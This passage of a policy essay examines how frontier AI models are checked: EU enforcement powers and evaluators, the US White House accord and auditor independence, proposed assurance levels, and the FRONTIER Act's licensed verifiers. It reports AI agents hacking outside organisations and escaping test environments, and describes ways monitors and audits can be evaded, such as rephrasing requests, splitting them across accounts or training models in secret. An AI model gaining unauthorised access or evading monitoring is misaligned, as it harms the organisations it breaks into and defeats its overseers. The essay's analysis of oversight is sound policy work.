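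The panel can force the AI Office to consider a warning but cannot force it to test the model. The panel also depends on the office for evidence. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer if a third of the panel agrees, but the office can refuse. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the rules provide no pay for preparing an alert on their own initiative, so members may have to research the least welcome warnings without pay.

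### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Office can't test every model, so the EU also relies on evaluators that developers appoint. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the rules for these evaluators. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act.

A developer that signs the chapter must normally have independent external evaluators assess its most advanced models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, the values computed inside it as it works, and the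 version with the fewest safeguards.

A developer is exempt from using an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Both exemptions could become loopholes. Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison between models relies partly on benchmark results, but models with similar scores can behave differently. The second exemption is understandable because qualified evaluators are so scarce, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered too little time or unattractive terms. The AI Office would have to check whether the developer had searched seriously.

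An early draft of the Code gave the AI Office a larger role, naming it as one of the bodies that could test models before release, The Decoder reported. Under the final version, developers find their own evaluators, which brings back the problem of companies choosing who checks them. The table shows how the role of these evaluators differs from that of the experts the Commission chooses.

| | Member of the scientific panel | Expert testing a model for the Commission | External evaluator under the Code |
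|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The Commission | The Commission | The developer |
| Safeguards for independence | No job or compromising contract with a provider during the term | The Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months | Must be independent of the developer |
| What they can see | Documents the Commission obtains, if the AI Office agrees | Up to everything an employee can see, including weights and source code | Adequate access, which can include a version with few safeguards |

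OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and IBM have signed the Code, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic and Amazon also signed in 2025. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign when the Code came out in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has to show that it has done so in some other way. Signing has a modest legal benefit, because the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

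### The first investigations

The Commission's first known use of its new powers came after AI agents attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

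Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the first requests to the scientific panel on 9 October. They covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions for an inspector, since the incidents exposed failures in the companies' controls.

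In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In these cases, the Commission has publicly confirmed using only its power to request information. It has not yet shown how well it can test a frontier model or what it would do with a bad result.

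The companies may have a good legal defence. Several lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support, since it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The courts may have to decide which reading is right.

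The answer will matter well beyond these two cases, because if the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Commission can't do much about a model that escapes or sabotages research inside the company.

### Enough people for the job?

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect. If the AI Office assigned six people to each of six developers, matching the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the unit would have nobody left to read safety reports, answer the panel's alerts or prepare for court.

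A narrower investigation is more realistic. The AI Office could probably manage several projects a year on the scale of METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's progress, and it can hire outside experts. But a developer that expects a large fine will hire excellent lawyers, and an evaluation that must hold up in court takes more work than one that only has to persuade other researchers.

Critics in Europe have already complained about the pace and resources of enforcement. In November several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They seem right, because the Commission's wide rights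 of access will not deter a developer that knows officials are too busy to use them.

### Authority over models built elsewhere

Most frontier models come from American companies, and American voters have no say in who runs the Commission, so it is unclear why officials in Brussels should decide whether a model built in San Francisco is safe enough. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Virkkunen's reply that good rules build the trust that innovation depends on.

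A company that sells into a market accepts its rules. European carmakers have to meet American safety standards to sell cars in the United States, and few people think this gives the US government control of German factories. The Code likewise covers developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Europeans bear some of the risk from these models, so their institutions have a legitimate interest in checking them.

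That answer is weaker when a model causes harm before anyone sells it. The Commission might then rely on harm to European organisations, so its question about where the EU was affected would be especially important.

The Commission also has interests of its own. The AI Office both polices and promotes European AI, and recently invited European providers to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. An American developer could reasonably ask whether the office would be as strict with the French company Mistral. The Commission negotiates trade with Washington, so it might, for reasons unrelated to safety, hesitate to fine OpenAI. Review by the Court of Justice offers some protection against an unfair fine but is less useful when the Commission is too timid to act.

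The Commission's power also depends on developers wanting European customers. A company could delay a release in Europe or leave the European market. A withdrawal order would not stop it from using the model internally or selling it elsewhere, and a recall would do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published.

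## Auditors hired by the developers: the White House accord and the proposed assurance levels

The United States has chosen to have each developer hire its own outside auditor, a much lighter arrangement than the EU's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

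### Four commitments and their deadlines

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The monitoring must cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

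The promise about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. The board committee would hear directly from the internal team and the auditor, which would make it harder for executives to suppress safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

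The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

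This order is strange, because the auditors will start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards for the controls. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported, since even a short audit takes several weeks.

### What the accord leaves open

Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a developer's controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer builds a monitor that flags only requests naming a known pathogen. If the monitor catches every such request, it is operating as intended, and the auditor can give a favourable report even though a user could avoid it by describing the pathogen without naming it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

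A developer can also choose a narrow scope, such as asking one firm to check only the cybersecurity monitoring of a single model. Under the four commitments, the auditor's report goes to the board, but no one has to publish it or show it to the government. The commitments also set no deadline for the audit, as Stan pointed out. If the audit finds a problem, the company has promised to fix it, but not to delay a release in the meantime.

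The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then reviews its own work. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on audit quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may do this work could bring it customers. But she describes the gap accurately, and her warning that technical evaluators and professional auditors each lack some of the other's skills applies to her own firm too.

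The phrase "auditor or evaluator" widens the gap, because a developer could hire someone to test a model's safeguards without ever having its own conduct audited. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, treats some third-party assessment mainly as extra capacity for developers. That is reasonable when a contractor runs biology tests for a developer with too few biologists, but the accord does not clearly prevent the developer from presenting the same contractor as its independent evaluator.

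Evaluators had proposed stricter conditions eleven days before the signing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise. It says AI companies should not own or govern these organisations, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should control what they write and be free to report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. The forum's founding members include METR and other evaluation groups, and their larger commercial competitors would find some of these conditions harder to meet.

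The definition matters for Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic has chosen. Anthropic's test rules out equity and financial dependence, and Accenture is so large that it hardly needs the fee. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help Accenture's clients use Claude. If that counts as significant business, Accenture would pass Anthropic's test but fail the evaluators' test.

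### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared eight months before the accord, gives the fullest account of what an audit should involve. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

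The levels are meant to deal with audits that are right about what they examined but misleading about the company as a whole. An auditor might approve a company's main product without knowing about an internal version with fewer safeguards. The developer might loosen a filter the day after the audit. A model might refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but answer it in harmless-looking pieces spread over several accounts. The public product might be secure while the computers that store the model's weights are easy to break into. Each higher level requires more time and deeper access to rule out these possibilities.

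| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | When it might be feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Ordinary programming access to several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; safety cases, samples of training logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
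| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

In an AAL-1 audit, which some professions would not call an audit, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what she can't test. She runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, with the safety filters on and off, and reads the documents the company provides. After three weeks, she might report that she found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She would probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and she would have no way of finding a model the company had not mentioned.

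In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, which they recommend as the minimum for all frontier AI. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats a sample of the company's own tests to check that it reported them accurately. She compares statistical patterns in the answers of the tested model and the model on sale to confirm that the two models are the same. She also reads the records of release decisions and interviews staff, because a company may not follow its written policies. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. But she examines only samples, so a company that set out to deceive her could keep the evidence elsewhere. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced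 developers.

An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. One important method is compute accounting, or tracking how the company uses its computing power. If a data centre's recorded use far exceeds what the company's known models can explain, the company may have trained a model in secret. At this level, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The remaining danger is sophisticated fraud, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment.

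At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company, perhaps with a government's help, is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams check each other's work, inspectors arrive without notice, and employees can earn a reward for revealing hidden computers. Auditors also take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" because rival states might need this much confidence before they trusted each other's promises about AI. An entirely new method of evasion could still succeed.

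METR has since gone beyond AAL-1 in some ways. Its study of Anthropic's research speed used interviews and internal data, as an AAL-2 audit would, but investigated only one question. Its embedded team has wider access but still cannot examine everything, so this arrangement falls short of AAL-3.

The accord doesn't require any particular level, so a developer could satisfy it with a three-week AAL-1 audit of one model, or with something weaker. Requiring companies to state the level of each audit would be an easy improvement, because readers could then tell a brief check from a long investigation. The levels still need work. The paper calls its descriptions preliminary sketches and its costs very uncertain, and proposes measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If they often disagree, the level will be a better guide to the effort that went into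 an audit than to how far to trust it.

### The client who pays

Under the accord, the developer chooses the auditor and will usually pay for the audit. A contract can forbid any bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. Other professions try to limit this pressure by questioning an auditor's independence when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its annual fees.

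Frontier AI has too few clients for that rule to work easily. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and had no other customers, would get about 17% of its income from each. It could lower that share by taking other work, but selling consulting to the same developers would create a new conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could also serve companies outside frontier AI.

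The best evidence on what happens when an auditor stops depending on the client comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Many polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

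Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then back-checked a random sample of these plants by repeating the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the back-checks earned more.

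Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new one, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent people.

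Plants with independently assigned auditors also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The trial is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their auditors. Because it changed several things at once, though, it can't show how much random assignment, the central fund and the back-checks each contributed to the improvement. Anyone copying the system would be wise to adopt all three.

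AI audits would also be harder to back-check. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number, whereas a second AI auditor could rerun a benchmark and still reasonably disagree with the first about whether a model would sabotage safety research. Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the job, but very few can assess a frontier developer. Random assignment would also expose each developer's secrets to more organisations over time.

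An equally important difference is who receives the audit. The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could punish plants and even close them, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a polluter. Auditors working under the accord report to the company's own board, so even an accurate audit might change nothing.

### What Enron changed

Financial auditing shows what a profession can fix while clients still pay their own auditors. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts and exaggerating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both if its auditors angered Enron's managers.

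Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law stops auditors from selling most consulting to the public companies they audit, and makes the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. A board committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, now hires the auditor. The accord borrows the idea of an independent committee but does not clearly give it the power to choose the reviewer, so the executives whose controls are under review could still make that choice.

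Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, supervises the board. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's AI task force, used to run the SEC.

The reforms did not remove the conflict of interest, since companies still pay their auditors. Audits also still miss large frauds, in Europe as well as America. Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for some of that time EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether the money was there. An AAL-1 auditor who accepts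 a developer's description of its own monitoring takes a similar risk.

Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. The new body could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and asking that auditor to repeat the work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. It could fine auditors or refer serious cases to the authorities. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete for staff with the companies it indirectly oversees.

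The paper also proposes two safeguards against capture: giving a large share of the board's seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. Involving several governments would make the body more acceptable abroad, but governments that disagree about AI might also disagree about whom to appoint and what standards to approve.

The paper argues for private auditors under public supervision rather than government auditors, partly to keep one institution from having all the power over AI. It also questions whether most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. The argument for dividing power is good, given the disputes over Anthropic described earlier, but the one about expertise is weaker because private auditors would have to hire from the same small group of people.

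That shortage would make it hard to punish a bad auditor. Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron, and four large firms have audited most big American companies since. A regulator that closed one of them would leave companies with little choice. If only two or three organisations could audit a frontier developer properly, an overseer would be even more reluctant to ban one. The paper suggests training academic researchers as part-time auditors, which could help, though it would take time.

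Auditors need protection as well as discipline, because a developer is usually much richer than its auditor and could sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. The paper therefore proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect auditors from such lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It warns against making this protection so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when something goes wrong.

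### A shared fund for audits

Every developer could pay into a shared fund that hires the auditors, so that no developer pays its own auditor directly. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture directly for now, has said it would prefer a shared fund or government money.

The cost would be small. If a year of AAL-3 auditing costs $5 million per company, in line with the paper's estimate of several million, auditing all six signatories would cost $30 million a year. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding when its president signed the accord, a thousand times the annual cost of the audits.

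Deciding who controls the fund would be harder. If payments were voluntary, a developer that disliked an auditor could threaten to stop paying. If the developers ran the fund together, they would all have an interest in choosing lenient auditors. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from threatening to stop paying, and an independent board could choose the auditors, perhaps at random from an accredited list. The PCAOB already gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies, although the fee pays for overseeing auditors, not for the audits themselves.

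Brundage and colleagues consider several other possible funders for audits, including insurers and the businesses that buy AI services. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want an accurate audit more than a flattering one. But no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for ordinary risks in the use of AI. A business customer cares most about whether the product will work safely for it, and may be less concerned with what the developer does with models it never sells.

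The paper recommends none of these options yet, because there is so little evidence about how they work. But it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to paying its own auditors. The accord sets the same deadline for hiring auditors. Contracts signed this month could entrench the practice, unless the companies agree to move the contracts to a shared fund later.

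Even a well-run fund would leave developers in control of access, as Anthropic is with METR, so the fund would need rules requiring developers to admit the auditor it chose. In financial auditing, if a client withholds important evidence, the auditor can decline to approve the accounts, and investors notice. The paper proposes that AI auditors similarly treat an unjustified refusal of access as a bad sign. This would put some pressure on a company with nervous investors or customers, but much less on one that could raise money anyway.

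### An industry regulator like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed the idea. FINRA is a private organisation that most American brokers must join to do business with the public. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

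FINRA oversees brokers directly, while the PCAOB oversees the auditors of other companies. A similar AI body could examine developers itself, or run the shared fund and assign auditors to its members. It could also write the common standard that the accord lacks. The signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Such a body could probably change its rules faster than Congress or the European Union, and its examiners could learn from problems at several developers. It could also punish a developer for ignoring an auditor, a power the accord gives nobody. Developers might share more with it than with a government, especially one that might pass their secrets to the officials who buy AI for the military.

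But FINRA has thousands of members, and no single broker pays for much of it or can easily dominate it. A frontier AI body might have five or six members, each able to hire away its best examiners and providing a large part of its budget. The members could also write rules that suited themselves and burdened smaller competitors. If they all wanted to release models faster, nobody inside the organisation would have much reason to object.

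FINRA's authority also comes from the law. An expelled broker loses most of its business because it can't legally deal with the public without being a member. Under a voluntary AI body, an expelled developer could keep selling its models, and a developer that expected strict treatment could decline to join. Hassabis's proposed body would therefore be closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA, and couldn't give auditors real power, unless a government made membership compulsory and kept the right to reject the body's rules.

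## Verifiers licensed by the state: the FRONTIER Act and the state laws

A government could leave the checking to private organisations but decide which of them may do it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this a regulatory market, and she developed the idea for AI with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps anyone build a biological weapon, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators. They devise the tests and requirements and enforce them, as a government agency would in ordinary regulation. The government revokes the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

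*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, summarises the case for this model before criticising it. Legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and rules written in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. If one verifier needs six weeks for an uplift trial and a rival can get an equally reliable answer in one week, developers will move to the rival and the public loses nothing. But developers would also move to a rival that was simply more lenient, so the government has to be able to tell better methods from lower standards.

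American bills call these licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

### The federal bill

In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft included federal licensing of IVOs. It would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

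The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a shorter bill drawn from that draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July. It is not law, and in early September LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed it waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors may well have to reintroduce theirs.

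### An audit and an assessment

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An auditor checks each year whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and an IVO judges whether the framework is good enough. Without the IVO, a developer could pass every audit by writing a weak framework and following it.

| | Annual compliance audit | IVO assessment |
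|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Who does the work | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
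| Start of the duty | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client |

The money thresholds cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. The largest developers need both checks, and the IVO's work must cover models that the developer uses only internally.

A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became more efficient, developers might train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could bring it under the law.

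### When is a risk acceptable?

The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as precautions good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It counts only if the model helped someone make or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

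This test is weaker than it may sound. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if its developer had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1% and the expected loss by $9 billion. British nuclear regulators require operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a similar rule would make the developer buy the safeguard.

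The test also allows a very useful model to be very dangerous, even if the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who benefit. In its favour, it makes the verifier state a trade-off that developers now make in private. But nobody can estimate the 1% in this example with much confidence. An IVO that wanted to please its client could write 0.1% instead, and the figure would be hard to disprove, so the bill depends heavily on who gets a licence.

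### Getting and losing a licence

An applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with the technology. The plan must also explain how the applicant will prescribe repairs and check that developers make them. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Taken literally, the second finding would be very hard to make, because safety tests cannot ensure much about how a model will behave in use.

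An IVO loses its licence if its plan proves materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if it loses its independence. It also loses the licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete or if it breaks its other duties under the bill.

Most importantly, the under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO can defend itself by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This defence gives the IVO a good reason to write down every problem it finds. It may also encourage long lists of minor recommendations, written mainly to protect the IVO, in which a reader could miss a serious one.

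The rules on money are less complete. The bill bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the audit's result. It leaves such rules for IVOs to the under secretary. The bill also sets no minimum length for an IVO's contract and does not require a developer to explain why it changed IVOs.

### A year under the bill

Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, has earned $12 billion over three years and spent $25 billion on AI. Both checks are in force. In January, Larkspur renews the Commerce Department registration it needs to develop or operate a frontier model.

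In February, Larkspur's auditor checks whether Larkspur did what it promised in its framework. The framework requires an uplift trial before every major release, and the auditor finds that Larkspur skipped one in November. She reports a material deviation. Larkspur has 30 days to publish a summary of her findings and a redacted copy of her report.

In March the IVO sends its own report to Larkspur and the under secretary at the same time. It finds that Larkspur's trials prove little even when the company runs them, because they consist of written questions and the danger comes from the model's ability to operate laboratory software. The IVO recommends new trials and a better system for monitoring users. Larkspur has 14 days to reply. It agrees to improve the monitoring but says new trials would take too long. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion, and writes that monitoring alone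 is not enough. By the thirtieth day, the under secretary has this opinion and the public has a redacted version of the original report.

Larkspur releases its next model in April anyway. Under the bill, it would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying one access or missing a deadline. But the bill does not clearly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The under secretary would have to write rules about when corrective action becomes compulsory, and much would depend on how strict those rules were. An IVO's approval is never a condition of release, so IVOs would be closer to auditors than to certifiers.

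In July, outside researchers show that the new model is much better at laboratory work than expected. The IVO concludes that even the repairs it recommended in March would no longer be enough. It must report this within seven days. Larkspur then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge the response. Larkspur must send both documents to the under secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. If the IVO believes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must also alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

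The IVO's second regular report comes in September. All year, Larkspur has also been sending the government quarterly summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

### The power to stop a model

The commerce secretary could suspend Larkspur's model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If there were no time to hear the company first, the secretary would have to say why in writing. This provisional order could last up to 45 days. Larkspur would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request.

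The secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings to keep the model suspended after that. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. It could also stop internal use and cover new models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

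The bill's procedure would be a clear improvement on the way the government suspended Fable 5. The secretary would have to publish a final order, give reasons for it, and state what would end it. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still give a different reason, as the Pentagon did when it called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

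The secretary need not publish a provisional order, and courts could not review it until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. A company could lose six weeks of sales to an unjustified suspension. The secretary must consult the under secretary, who runs the technical work, but may ignore the advice.

The bill is weakest when a danger is serious but not imminent. In March, Larkspur's IVO found the biology safeguards inadequate, but nobody had clear authority to delay the April release. By July there might have been grounds for an emergency order, but the model had already been on sale for three months.

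### Illinois, California and Virginia

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, credits Virginia, Illinois and California with preparing the way for outside audits. Their laws differ greatly, and only Illinois requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

| State | What its 2026 legislation does | Must a developer hire an outsider? | Date |
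|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires a yearly audit of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Sets up state designation of IVOs and a register of auditors | No | Criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028, register by 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Orders a study of whether the state should have a framework for IVOs | No | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

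The federal audit clause closely follows the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May. Both let the auditor see unredacted records, forbid fees that depend on the result, and allow the developer to restrict note-taking and copying. The Illinois clause is stronger in one respect. It has the auditor test compliance with the law's whole section on safety frameworks, so the auditor could object that a framework omits a required subject. The federal auditor only checks the developer's conduct against what the framework contains.

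Illinois officials may see less of an audit than officials would under the FRONTIER Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the signed Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary and the attorney general could read an IVO's full report on request, and the under secretary could review redactions that an official thought too broad. The Illinois law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

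California has so far regulated auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage an IVO. The companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will stop unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law. It also bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Removing that ban makes it easier for a developer to reward a friendly auditor.

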